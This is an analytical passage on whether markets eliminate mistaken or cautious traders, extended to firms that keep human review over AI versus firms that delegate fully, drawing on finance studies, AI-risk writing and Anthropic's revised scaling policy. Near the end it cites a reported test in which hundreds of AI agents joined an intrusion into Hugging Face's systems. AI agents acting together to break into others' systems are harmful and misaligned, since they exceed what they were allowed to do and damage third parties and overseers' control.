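In some of the models, a mistaken trader outlasted an accurate one because his error made him save more. In others, his error made him spend more, and his wealth fell relative to the accurate trader's. Only evidence can show whether people who misjudge the odds tend to save too much or too little.

### Biased traders who also overspend

Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive*, studied this question in a laboratory experiment. Subjects divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens another door with nothing behind it. The contestant's first pick is right only one time in three, so the other closed door hides the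 prize two times in three, but most people think the two doors are equally likely to hide it.

Most subjects in the main version of the experiment formed severely biased beliefs. These subjects also consumed too much and therefore invested too little, while the minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the best possible amount. Kendall and Oprea regard this result as strong support for the market selection hypothesis.

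The effects of inaccurate beliefs and higher spending add up. Suppose people bet on the two doors in the repeated betting market described earlier. A trader who gives each door an even chance has a belief error of 0.057 a round, so his wealth relative to an accurate trader's halves about every 12 rounds. If he also spends 10% of his wealth each round while the accurate trader spends 5%, it halves about every 6 rounds.

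Saving more could not have made up for his mistake. Even if he spent nothing, he would gain only 0.051 a round on a rival who spends 5%. Saving matters much more when the mistake is small. A trader who put the chance at 63% would lose only 0.003 a round through his beliefs, and could offset that by spending 4.7% of his wealth instead of 5%. The experiment is therefore most informative about large errors. Whether mildly mistaken people also overspend is a separate question, and it would matter more for who survives.

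The link between bias and overspending may arise because avoiding each takes the same careful reasoning. In the laboratory, both tasks have a correct answer. Outside it, spending also depends on age, family and taste, which have little to do with skill at these tasks. The experiment studied mistaken traders but not cautious ones.

### Correct prices without elimination

*Are Judgment Errors Reflected in Market Prices and Allocations* (2004) describes an earlier experiment that used the same puzzle to study prices instead of survival. Prices reflected the error when everyone in the group made it, but two people without the bias were enough to bring prices to the correct level.

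It makes sense that two accurate traders are enough to correct the price, because they have to outbid each other until no profit is left, while a single one can buy slightly above the wrong price and keep the difference. Two accurate traders also have more effect in the experiment than they would in the betting market. If two of six equally rich traders knew the answer there, the security on the other closed door would cost 56 cents instead of 67, because each trader would stake only his own wealth according to his own belief. Laboratory sums are small, so the accurate subjects probably had less reason to hold back than an investor with his whole fortune at stake.

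Prices in this experiment became accurate while the mistaken traders were still in the market. This fits Fama's argument better than Cootner's. Fama argued that a few well-informed traders are enough to make prices accurate, while Cootner argued that those traders must first grow rich.

Mistaken people can also lose influence by staying out of a market. Enke, Graeber and Oprea note that experimenters usually force subjects to make hard decisions, whereas people outside the laboratory can avoid a market if they doubt their own judgment. Their *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* reports experiments with betting markets, auctions and committee decisions, using 15 tasks that commonly produce reasoning errors. Self-selection strongly reduced some of the errors but did not change others. Much of the difference depended on whether people knew how good their own answers were.

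Suppose 20 people know that an event has a two-thirds chance of happening and 80 think the chance is one half. If everyone stakes $10, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens will trade at 53 cents. If the accurate people are more confident and stake $40 each, the price rises to 58 cents. If instead the mistaken people are more confident and stake $20 each while the accurate people stake $10, it falls to 52 cents. These differences arise before anyone has lost money, so a price can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to past wins and losses.

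### Telling exit from learning

Auctions let economists study exit directly. Suppose an item is worth $10 to everyone, but five bidders don't know this and form estimates equally likely to fall anywhere between $6 and $14. The highest estimate will average about $12.67. If everyone bids a dollar below their own estimate, the winner pays $11.67 on average and loses $1.67. Economists call this the winner's curse. Experienced bidders suffer less from it than beginners, which looks like learning.

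Casari, Ham and Kagel, in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects*, found that some of the improvement among experienced bidders occurs because those who go bankrupt are less likely to return. Suppose half of all beginners lose $2 per auction on average and the rest gain $1, so the overall average is a loss of 50 cents. If none of the losers returns, the average becomes a gain of $1, although nobody has learned anything. Standard statistical methods did not detect this effect. Casari and colleagues could identify it only because they controlled the experimental conditions, which researchers using trading records cannot do.

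### What individual investors lose in Taiwan

Trading records provide much larger samples than experiments. The Taiwan Stock Exchange gave Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee, Yu-Jane Liu and Terrance Odean records of every transaction from 1992 to 2006, with a code that identifies each trader. The data cover trades worth about $10 trillion.

Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) found in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading* that trading cost individual investors as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year, while institutions gained 1.5 points. UC Davis' summary of the study, *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, reports that foreign institutions earned half of the institutional profits. At those rates, individuals' holdings would halve relative to institutions' in about 13 years if nobody added or withdrew money.

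People do add money, though, and by the study's figures they would not need to add much to keep pace with the institutions. The losses equaled 2.8% of Taiwan's total personal income and 3.8% of the individuals' holdings, so those holdings were worth about three quarters of a year's income. To keep pace, individuals would have to add 5.3% of their holdings each year, or about 3.9% of their income. A population that puts 4% of its income into stocks every year could therefore keep losing at this rate indefinitely without its share of the market shrinking.

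Losses alone do not confirm the market selection hypothesis, mainly because the models assume that each trader lives off an initial fortune, which makes a run of losses permanent. In Taiwan, traders could replace their losses with wages, and in the betting market, newly arriving mistaken traders replaced the money that others had lost.

The individuals may also have lost money for reasons other than worse beliefs. Nearly all of their trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade at once with someone already waiting. An investor who needs cash for a house may place such an order without any opinion about the company.

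### How many day traders are skilled

Day traders buy and sell the same stock on the same day, so they are almost certainly speculating. In an average year, about 450,000 people in Taiwan did this, and their day trades made up 17% of all trading. About 277,000 of them day traded more than roughly $20,000 of stock in the year, and about one in five of this group made a profit after costs.

Some of those profits must have been luck. Gladyrev, Powell and Shestakova (2014), in *The Effect of Financial Selection in Experimental Asset Markets*, state that the exit of losers changes how the remaining traders behave if success depends at least partly on behavior, whereas if success is all luck, the traders who stay are no different from those who leave.

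Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The cross-section of speculator skill*, separated luck from skill by ranking traders on one year's results and measuring how they did the next year. The table shows average daily returns in the second year, adjusted for overall market movements.

| Group, chosen by the previous year's record | Before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 with the best returns for their risk | +0.613% | +0.379% |
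| The 500 with the largest volume of day trades | +0.144% | −0.074% |
| The lowest-ranked traders | −0.115% | −0.289% |

Some traders are clearly skilled. Of the people who traded in two successive years, 6.6% made money in both, compared with the 3.9% expected if luck alone decided profits. But only about 4,000 people, fewer than 1% of day traders, went on to make reliable profits after costs.

If a trader could earn the best 500's daily return of 0.379% on all his capital, 250 days a year, and reinvest everything, his capital would grow 2.6-fold a year and 1,000-fold in just over seven years. A few such traders would soon own the market. In fact, predictably profitable traders never accounted for more than a small part of day trading, probably because their methods don't work with large sums. Barber and colleagues found that the best traders earned more in small companies' shares, where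 a big order moves the price against the buyer. Selection through compounding requires winners to reinvest their profits as successfully as they earned them, which may not be possible for traders whose skill is predicting a small stock's price over the next half hour.

### Losers who stay

Losses could also remove traders by making them give up. *Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measured how often day traders quit. Of people who had day traded on at least ten days, 44% were still doing so a year later, 24% after two years and 15% after three. Traders who lost about 0.3% a day were only 6% more likely to quit than those who barely made a profit, while those who lost about 0.9% a day were 72% more likely to quit.

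Losing made much less difference to whether experienced day traders kept trading. Barber and colleagues found that among people with at least 50 days of day trading, 95.3% of past losers traded again within the following 12 months, compared with 96.4% of past winners.

That understates the effect of exit, because the percentages are the chances of returning after a single month of trading, and small monthly differences accumulate. If both rates stayed constant, 18% of the losers and 27% of the winners would still be trading after 36 active months. Exit alone would then double the ratio of winners to losers about every five years.

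Profitable traders still did not come to dominate day trading. Throughout 1995 to 2006, only about 5% of each month's day traders had at least ten days of experience and a profitable record. The number of day traders and their share of total volume showed no trend over the last decade of the data. The published version, *Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2020), attributes 74% of day-trading volume to people with a history of losses and estimates that 97% of day traders are likely to lose money in the future.

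Newcomers can keep most of a market's traders unskilled, even if every losing trader quits promptly. The 2018 draft gives an example in which 21 people start trading each year. Twenty have no skill, lose $1 and leave after a year. One is skilled, makes $1 a year and stays for ten years. At any time there are 20 unskilled traders and 10 skilled ones, and the group loses $10 a year. The skilled share rises from 1 in 21 among beginners to 1 in 3 among active traders, and it stays there.

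Barber and colleagues use a numerical example to test whether people might sensibly trade to find out if they are skilled. If new traders enter at a steady rate, a beginner with no special knowledge can expect a lifetime profit only if day traders as a group make money. As a group, day traders lost money after costs in each of the 15 years studied. In the example, the average beginner can expect to lose 48 cents over his trading life.

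### Why people keep going

Losing traders may stay in the market because they misread their own records. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, propose that investors judge their ability by the gains and losses on shares they have sold and ignore those on shares they still hold. Suppose someone invests equal amounts in ten stocks. Five rise by 10% and five fall by 12%. If he sells only the five that rose, every sale shows a profit, although his portfolio has lost 1%. In experiments and among customers of a Dutch bank, Gödker and colleagues found that people who more often sold at a gain were overconfident about their investing ability.

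Other traders may know that they are losing money and continue because they enjoy trading. Barber and colleagues cite evidence that individual investors in Taiwan traded less after the country introduced a national lottery, which suggests that some of them treated the stock market as a form of gambling. These people need not have any mistaken belief, and they will keep trading for as long as their other income can cover their losses. The hope of a jackpot explains less of this behavior, because day trading rarely offers one. Day traders' yearly returns were slightly skewed toward losses, while holding a single Taiwanese stock offered a much better chance of a very large gain.

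### Trading for a living

People who try to live off trading fit the models better than those who can also draw on wages from a job. *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), by Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti, follows everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of those who persisted for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and only 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage. Even after others had quit, the remaining traders were not, as a group, good at trading.

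The 97% in Brazil is the share of people who lost money over their whole record, while the similar figure from Taiwan is the share whose past results predict future losses. The Brazilian figures measure earnings and persistence, not shares of wealth. Even the successful few may never gain much influence on prices, because people who live off their trading have to withdraw their profits. In the terms of the survival index, they consume what equally skilled amateurs could reinvest.

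Professionals trade with other people's money, which changes how selection would work. Thomas Oberlechner and Carol Osler found in *Survival of Overconfidence in Currency Markets* (2012) that experienced currency dealers were no less overconfident than dealers with shorter careers. The study measures attitudes, not trading wealth. A bank's dealer trades within limits that the bank sets, so a good year gives him more influence only if the bank raises those limits, and a bad year removes him only if the bank dismisses him.

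Comparing dealers with different amounts of experience also mixes the effect of dealers leaving with the effect of dealers changing in confidence. Suppose 50 of 100 new dealers are overconfident. Over ten years, banks dismiss 35 of these and 25 of the other 50, which leaves 15 overconfident dealers and 25 others. If a run of good results then makes five of the others overconfident, half of the remaining 40 are overconfident. That is the same fraction as at the start, even though banks dismissed overconfident dealers at a higher rate. Gervais and Odean proposed a model in 2001 in which success makes investors overconfident because they give their own ability too much credit. Only a study that follows the same dealers over time could reveal this effect.

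### Fees, speed and discounts

About 70% of what Taiwan's day traders lost went to trading costs rather than to other traders. As a group they lost 0.07% a day before costs and 0.24% after them. On Barber and colleagues' assumptions, a purchase and sale cost 0.1% in commissions and 0.3% in tax, so roughly half of the day traders' losses went to the government.

Trading costs reduce the returns of frequent traders, whatever they believe. Suppose two investors share the same false opinion about a stock, but one buys and holds it while the other trades it every morning. The daily trader will lose money much faster, and the one who holds will keep influencing the price with that false opinion.

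Lower trading costs can also make a trader profitable. The 0.379% in the table is based on a heavily discounted commission of 0.05% per trade. At the legal maximum of 0.1425%, the best 500 traders would have kept 0.241%, and the number of reliably profitable traders would have fallen from about 4,000 to about 1,000. Most of the apparently skilled traders therefore owed their profits after costs to low commissions as well as skill. A trader who buys and sells with all his capital 100 times a year ends the year with about 17% less at the maximum rate than at the discounted one, even if he makes the same choices.

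The best traders may also simply be quicker. They earned more around earnings announcements, and about 64% of their trades came from aggressive orders. Barber and colleagues suspect that these traders react faster than others to changing conditions, though they can't rule out inside information in some cases. Suppose news raises a share's value from $100 to $101. Two traders see at once that $101 is right, but one buys at $100 and the other, a moment later, at $100.80. After costs of about 40 cents, the first makes 60 cents and the second loses 20. Judged by their profits, one would look like a good trader and the other a bad one, although they agreed about what the share was worth.

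If speed decides which traders survive, prices may respond to news sooner, but they will not necessarily reflect better judgment about anything that takes longer than a day to find out, such as whether a company's profits will last.

### What a decisive test would need

A test of the hypothesis has to follow the same accounts from their first deposit and record every payment in and out. Suppose an account starts with $10,000, its owner adds $3,000 a year, and after two years it holds $12,000. The balance has grown by 20%, but the owner has put in $16,000 and lost a quarter of it. A researcher who saw only the balances would count him as a survivor, even though his balance grew only because he added money from his salary. The same researcher would underrate a good trader who withdraws his profits.

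Researchers need to measure traders' beliefs by something other than profit, or the test assumes what it should prove. The share of wealth a trader stakes can help reveal his beliefs, but one stake is not enough. A bettor who stakes 55% of his wealth on an event at a price of 50 cents may be a full Kelly bettor who thinks the chance is 55%, or the half-cautious trader from the betting market, who knows that it is 60%. If the price is 58 cents, the first still stakes 55%, but the second stakes 59%. A researcher could also ask traders for forecasts before they trade and score the forecasts against the outcomes. Without forecasts or stakes at more than one price, a researcher could mistake the cautious trader for an inaccurate one, and wrongly conclude that a market that eliminated him had eliminated an error.

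Prediction markets such as Kalshi come closest to meeting these conditions, because forecasts can be checked against known outcomes. Polymarket, one of the largest, records its trades on a public blockchain, so a researcher could calculate every account's gains and check whether prices become more accurate as money moves to the better forecasters. If prices are accurate, contracts that trade at 60 cents should pay out 60% of the time, and detecting a gap of five percentage points with reasonable confidence would take about 380 independent contracts. But one person can use several accounts, and the record doesn't show whether a new deposit comes from wages or from profits on another exchange.

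The time needed to detect selection is a harder obstacle. In the earlier example, it took about 1,550 rounds before luck was unlikely to hide the gap between the Kelly bettor and the half-cautious one, or more than six years at one bet per trading day. The problem is worse in the stock market, where Yan's calibration suggests that traders with mistaken beliefs can be eliminated extremely slowly. Pooling data from many traders shortens the wait only if they bet on different events, because traders who bet on the same events share the same luck.

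Laboratory experiments can avoid some of these problems by using short rounds and closing the market to outside money. An experimenter could run one market in which bankrupt traders stay out and another in which newcomers with fresh money replace them, then compare how much wealth the accurate traders hold in each. To test caution, the experimenter could offer disaster insurance to some randomly chosen groups but not others, and see whether fearful people grow richer only when they can't buy it, as in the model of Cogley and his co-authors.

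## Businesses that delegate to AI with caution

The claim that competition will eliminate careful businesses comes from recent writing on AI risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tries to seize power. Competition between firms is one cause they describe. They expect AI to become better and faster than people at decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use. Firms with strict human oversight would then probably be at a serious disadvantage against firms that cede substantial control to AI, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". In their summary, they write more confidently that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

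In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly predict that competitors will outpace those who "refuse to rely on AI to guide decisions". But a firm can rely on AI and still check its work. A bank might let AI assess every loan application and require an employee's approval for loans above $100,000. Evidence that firms with AI outgrow firms without it would support this prediction, but it wouldn't show that this bank will lose to one that lets AI make every loan decision.

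Both works argue the point without modeling competing firms or measuring what oversight costs them. Kulveit and colleagues cite two business books to support the claim that AI will have an advantage in making decisions, and the trajectory they plot concerns wages. Hendrycks and colleagues cite one source. The question remains open, and Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that their field study how delegation to AI evolves and when selection favors cautious agents over overconfident ones.

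### From traders to firms

The finance results apply to this claim only if each quantity in them has a counterpart in business.

| In the market models | For a business that uses AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth share | Market share | A firm can lose share while its sales grow |
| Growth rate | Reinvested profit relative to capital | Owners may take the profit out, and outsiders may put money in |
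| Belief error | Poor decisions, by people or by AI | No market price shows how good a decision was |
| Caution | Cost of human review, and tasks the firm won't give to AI | Review can also improve the work |
| A losing bet | A costly failure that AI causes | Other people may bear the loss |

Lower costs make a firm grow faster only if it reinvests the savings. For example, a firm with $10 million of capital and $10 million of yearly sales saves $200,000 a year if dropping human review cuts its costs by 2% of sales. If it reinvests all of the savings and earns as much on the new capital as on the old, its capital grows 2 percentage points a year faster. If the owners take half of the savings as dividends, the advantage falls to 1 point.

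A firm may check AI's work because it wrongly believes AI is unreliable, which is a belief error, or because it knows the odds and wants to avoid a rare disaster, which is caution. Outsiders see the same behavior in both cases. If AI really is unreliable for the task, the firm that checks is right, and a rival that doesn't check has the belief error.

### An illustration of growth and failure

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not estimates. Two firms of equal size both use AI. The cautious one has people check any decision that could do serious damage, and the other delegates fully. Full delegation adds 2 points of growth a year, but each year it also brings a chance p of a failure that destroys 40% of the firm. Human review prevents such failures. The logarithm of the delegating firm's size relative to the cautious firm's then changes each year, on average, by

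0.02 + p × log 0.6 = 0.02 − 0.51p.

This is negative if p exceeds about 3.9%, and the cautious firm then grows faster in the long run. The delegating firm has the higher average return until p reaches about 5%, because a 5% chance of losing 40% is an average loss of 2%. If p lies between these two values, delegation looks better by average return, but a firm that delegates will fall behind in the long run.

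| Yearly chance of failure | Delegation's advantage in average return | Delegation's advantage in growth rate | Long-run result | Chance that the delegating firm is ahead after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.0 points | +2.0 points | cautious firm's relative size halves in 35 years | 100% |
| 2% | +1.2 points | +1.0 points | cautious firm's relative size halves in 71 years | 82% |
| 4.5% | +0.2 points | −0.3 points | delegating firm's relative size halves in 232 years | 63% |
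| 10% | −2.1 points | −3.1 points | delegating firm's relative size halves in 22 years | 35% |

One failure wipes out about 25 years of extra growth, so after ten years a delegating firm is ahead of a cautious one only if it has never failed. Even if p is 10%, 59% of delegating firms have not failed after five years and are ahead, so a manager who watched his rivals over that time could easily conclude that caution is a losing strategy.

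Worse failures slow long-run growth far more than they lower the average return. If a failure destroyed 90% of the firm, the cautious firm would grow faster whenever p exceeded 0.9%, although delegation would have the higher average return until p reached 2.2%. If a failure destroyed the whole firm, any chance of failure would eventually ruin a delegating firm.

The cautious firm's advantage also depends on how well its review works. If review prevents only half of the failures, p must exceed 7.8% for caution to raise the firm's growth. If review doesn't prevent failures but limits each one to a 10% loss, the threshold is 4.9%. A firm whose review catches nothing pays for it without reducing its losses.

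Firms can also delegate only some tasks. If the yearly chance of failure is 4%, a firm that delegates half its work, gaining 1 point of growth and risking a 20% loss, outgrows a firm that delegates everything, much as a fractional Kelly bettor outgrows one who stakes too much. It also outgrows a cautious firm that delegates nothing, but only by about 0.1% a year.

The claim about oversight depends mostly on the size of the growth advantage from full delegation, and the results change if that advantage is large. If full delegation added 20 points of growth a year and never failed, the cautious firm's relative size would halve in about 3.5 years. The cautious firm would grow faster only if the yearly chance of failure exceeded 39%.

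### Evidence on the size of the edge

Programming is the best-measured case. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, saved 180% more sets of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, developers launched more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise.

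Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. With that elasticity and equal weights on the two, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise finished output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

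Kulveit and colleagues could take this as support, since it makes people the bottleneck that a less careful firm would remove. But the production model treats human effort as an input to finished software. With equal weights again, a firm with 2.8 times as much code and half the human effort would finish 37% less software than it did before AI. The dispute is over whether firms can sell software that nobody has reviewed. The study doesn't compare developers who review AI's code with developers who don't, and it could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

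If sales rose in proportion to releases, a one-time 30% gain would equal 13 years of the illustration's 2-point annual edge. But use of new apps stayed flat, which suggests that sales didn't rise in proportion. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 30 million sets of changes by 160,000 developers, gives a much smaller effect for programmers as a whole. AI wrote an estimated 29% of the Python functions in the United States, and this raised quarterly output by 3.6%.

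One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* estimates how much time a person saves by giving AI a seven-hour task and reviewing the result. It uses a test in which versions of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, matched or beat human experts 72% of the time. The person spends an hour evaluating the answer and does the task himself if the answer is bad, which saves him three hours on average. Of the four hours he still spends, about two go to redoing the failed 28%, one to checking, and about one to instructing the AI. Someone who skipped the check would save about six hours. Of his three extra hours, one would come from not checking and two from handing over bad work that a careful person would have redone, so most of his advantage would last only as long as nobody objected to the bad work.

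Startup founders report uneven gains from AI. The blogger Antoine Buteau summarizes a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper in which Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups. Founders who used AI estimated that without it they would need, on average, 55% more employees to do the same work, but the median estimate was 17% and the most common was zero. Founders who had deliberately built AI into their workflows put the figure at 91%, while those whose staff used it informally put it at 24%.

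If wages would make up half of a firm's costs without AI, these two answers imply savings of about 24% and 10% of costs. If firms reinvested all of their savings, this gap of 14 points would be closer to the fast version of the illustration than to the slow one. However, the figures are the founders' own guesses, and firms that reorganize around AI may differ in other ways. The gap is also between firms that redesigned their work and firms that didn't, and a redesigned workflow can include human review.

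In the same survey, most founders preferred to keep people involved. On average, they put the chance of delegating customer service to people working with AI at 74%, compared with 42% for people alone and 39% for AI alone. To separate caution from belief, Colaiacovo and Koning showed some founders optimistic information about AI's performance and others pessimistic information. The optimistic information raised founders' estimates of how often AI matches a skilled person by about 5 points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points. Founders who agreed about how well AI performs still differed widely in what they would let it do. Some are therefore cautious in the finance models' sense, and better information alone won't change their minds.

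Only one of these studies directly compares full delegation with supervised use. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 81 groups of three people traded colored chips whose value to each player was private. In one game, players could ask an AI advisor to propose a move, which they could change. In another, an AI coach commented on the move they had planned. In a third, they could use an AI delegate that acted without their approval. All three used the same model.

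Groups with access to the delegate captured about 62% of the possible gains from trade, against 54% for groups without AI in an earlier study. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing several kinds of help at once. Access to the advisor or the coach made almost no difference, because players changed or ignored much of what the AI suggested and went back to cautious, even-handed swaps. Even so, 44% of players said they would choose the advisor again, and only 19% the delegate. The AI took more than 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which may have reduced the benefit of the advisor and the coach more than that of the delegate, since players still had to act on their suggestions.

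Human oversight did have a cost in this experiment, but little of that cost became an advantage over careful players. In games where the delegate was available, even the offers that players made without AI produced larger joint gains than in the other games. A cautious player did better because others were delegating, which is the opposite of what happens in the betting market. The game had no rare disaster for oversight to prevent, so it could not show the benefit of caution.

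### Who bears the losses

In the illustration, the delegating firm bears all the damage from its failures. If half of the damage fell on customers, lenders or the public instead, each failure would shrink the firm by 20%, and the cautious firm would grow faster only if p exceeded 9%. A firm can therefore outgrow a cautious rival with a policy that loses money overall once the losses to others are counted. Liability rules that made the firm pay in full would bring the threshold back to 3.9%.

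Insurance also helps the firm that delegates. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a premium equal to the average loss, the firm swaps a rare 40% loss for a small yearly payment, and it outgrows the cautious firm as long as p is below about 5%. At a p of 4.5%, a delegating firm grows 0.3% a year slower than the cautious one without insurance and 0.2% faster with it. If the insurer charged 25% more, the threshold would fall back to about 4%. In the bond economy of Cogley and his co-authors, the fearful trader grew richer because the lack of an insurance market led him to save. Here, a lack of insurance would help the cautious firm because its rival would bear the full loss.

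Investors can pool much of the risk, as an insurer would. At a p of 4.5%, an investor who divided his money evenly among 100 delegating firms each year would see it grow about 0.2% a year faster than the cautious firm, even though each of the 100 would tend to shrink relative to that firm. He cares about the average return because one firm's failure hardly affects him. Outside money may therefore flow to firms whose policy would ruin them if they had only their own profits to fund them.

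This works only if the firms fail at different times. If all 100 ran on the same AI system and one fault hit them together, the investor would lose 40% of everything, and his threshold would also be 3.9%. An insurer covering the same 100 firms would face the same problem.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model shared failures of this kind among AI systems. Copies of one system run on the same software and computers, so a single fault can affect all of them. As an example of many agents misbehaving at once, they cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their model, an AI system that spends resources on helping people multiplies more slowly in normal times but recovers better after a shared failure, because people restore the helpful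 systems first. Helpful systems can therefore grow faster in the long run.

The advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems were helpful, or if the systems can restore themselves. Similarly, a cautious firm has this advantage only if customers and lenders can tell, after an industry-wide accident, which firms had been checking the AI's work. If enough customers then moved to the cautious firm to make it 10% larger, the threshold in the illustration would fall from 3.9% to 3.3%.

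### Funding, customers and how long the edge lasts

A cautious firm can survive a competitive disadvantage if someone else funds it. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to prefer firms that can expand without hiring people. *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, offers some evidence by comparing startups built around AI with others of the same industry and age in the United States and in the startup program Y Combinator. It reports that the AI-built startups had 25% fewer employees and about 15% lower shares of managers and entry-level workers, but comparable valuations. Investors therefore paid about a third more per employee. If capital were generally leaving other startups, investors would also be expected to pay more for the AI-built companies as a whole, and they didn't. A smaller payroll does make the same money last longer. These findings don't show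 which startups check what their AI does.

Loyal customers could also pay for caution. In the firm with $10 million of capital and $10 million of sales, the 2-point edge would disappear if customers paid 2% more for work that a person had checked. This is plausible for medical advice or legal contracts, where customers know how much a mistake would hurt them, but much less plausible for product descriptions. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that both efficiency and demand for a plant's products help it survive.

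The growth advantage from full delegation eliminates cautious firms only if it lasts, and does limited damage if it fades. If full delegation adds 20 percentage points to annual growth at first, but the advantage halves every two years as review gets cheaper and rivals copy each other's methods, the cautious firm ends up 44% smaller than if it had delegated fully and then stops losing ground. If the advantage starts at 2 points, the permanent loss is under 6%.

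One theoretical model suggests that firms that fully delegate strategy to AI may leave room for others. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (*Strategy Science*) models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model from a huge catalog. Each agent predicts the results of every option, picks the best and learns from what happens, but never finds out what the rejected options would have earned.

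The agents end up in a self-confirming equilibrium. They predict the results of their own choices almost perfectly, so they see no reason to change, even if the catalog contains a better option they haven't tried. For instance, an agent might expect $10 million a year from its current model and $8 million from an alternative that would actually earn $14 million. The current model keeps earning $10 million, as predicted, so the agent never tries the alternative.

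Profits can stay high in this equilibrium, so widespread delegation doesn't necessarily lead to competition strong enough to eliminate a slightly less efficient firm. A manager could restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalog. But the better the firm is doing, the less reason he has to disturb it, so he may never add one even if it would be valuable. The model doesn't include cautious firms competing with fully delegating ones, so it can't show which would win.

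### A policy that changed before anyone was eliminated

Firms may also give up caution because they expect to lose if they keep it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a documented case, although its caution concerned building AI, not delegating to it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links its safeguards to how dangerous its models could become. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. The version of the policy that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that commitment.

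Anthropic (2026) explained the new version in a post that doesn't mention the pause. The company wrote that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company alone would find the strictest safeguards very hard to achieve. Press reports mention competition more openly. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

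The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fullest account. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but that it looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic said in the February post that it had introduced its current safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but it changed the policy because of what it expected stricter ones to cost. The change was partial. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' measures if they are more effective and cost about the same. The July policy also contains commitments that apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other developers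 are doing the same.

There were fewer pause commitments after February than before, but no careful developer had gone out of business, and the drop didn't require any shift in market share. Someone comparing the two counts might credit selection, when the cause was a decision made before any such losses. A company's account of its own motives isn't proof that competition caused the decision either, since competition is also a convenient reason to give for dropping an expensive promise.

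The prediction that competition eliminates cautious firms can fulfill itself if firms act on it. Suppose each of five firms will keep its human review as long as at least two of the others do. All five will keep it if they expect the others to, and all five will drop it if they expect the others to drop it, even though review costs the same in both cases. Caution could then disappear from the industry without competition having driven any firm out of business.

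### How far the comparison holds

The argument for comparing businesses with traders is that both grow from what they keep, so a rare large loss reduces growth more than its average suggests. Kulveit and colleagues compare the firms' efficiency but don't weigh it against such losses. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy or grow wealthier while their influence on the economy shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The cautious bettor who grew richer while his share went to zero was relatively disempowered, and losing market share doesn't by itself lead to absolute disempowerment.

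There are also strong reasons to doubt the comparison. In the closed betting market, the half-cautious trader's disadvantage disappeared once the mistaken traders had lost their money, but review costs continue. A firm that spends 2% of its sales on checking still spends 2% after its careless rivals have taken most of the market. Its position is closer to that of the half-cautious trader in the market where new money from mistaken traders kept arriving.

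Customers can also leave much faster than wealth compounds. Suppose two firms sell identical products, and the delegating firm's costs are 2% lower than the cautious firm's. If the delegating firm cuts its price to match its costs, all the customers will go to it unless the cautious firm matches the price. If the cautious firm sells $50 million a year, matching costs it $1 million a year, and a reserve of $10 million lasts ten years. In that time its rival has a 26% chance of at least one serious failure if p is 3%, and a 65% chance if p is 10%. The cautious firm's survival then depends on its reserves, as in Dutta and Radner's model, and little on growth rates.

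Finally, in the models, each event's probability stays fixed long enough to affect which traders survive. AI systems change from one year to the next, and so does their chance of failing. To tell a yearly failure rate of 2% from one of 6%, a researcher would need a year of records from roughly 100 firms, and even then would expect only two failures in one case and six in the other. If the firms used the same AI system, their failures wouldn't be independent and the records would be even less informative. By the time enough failures had accumulated to tell the rates apart, most of the firms would be using a different system.
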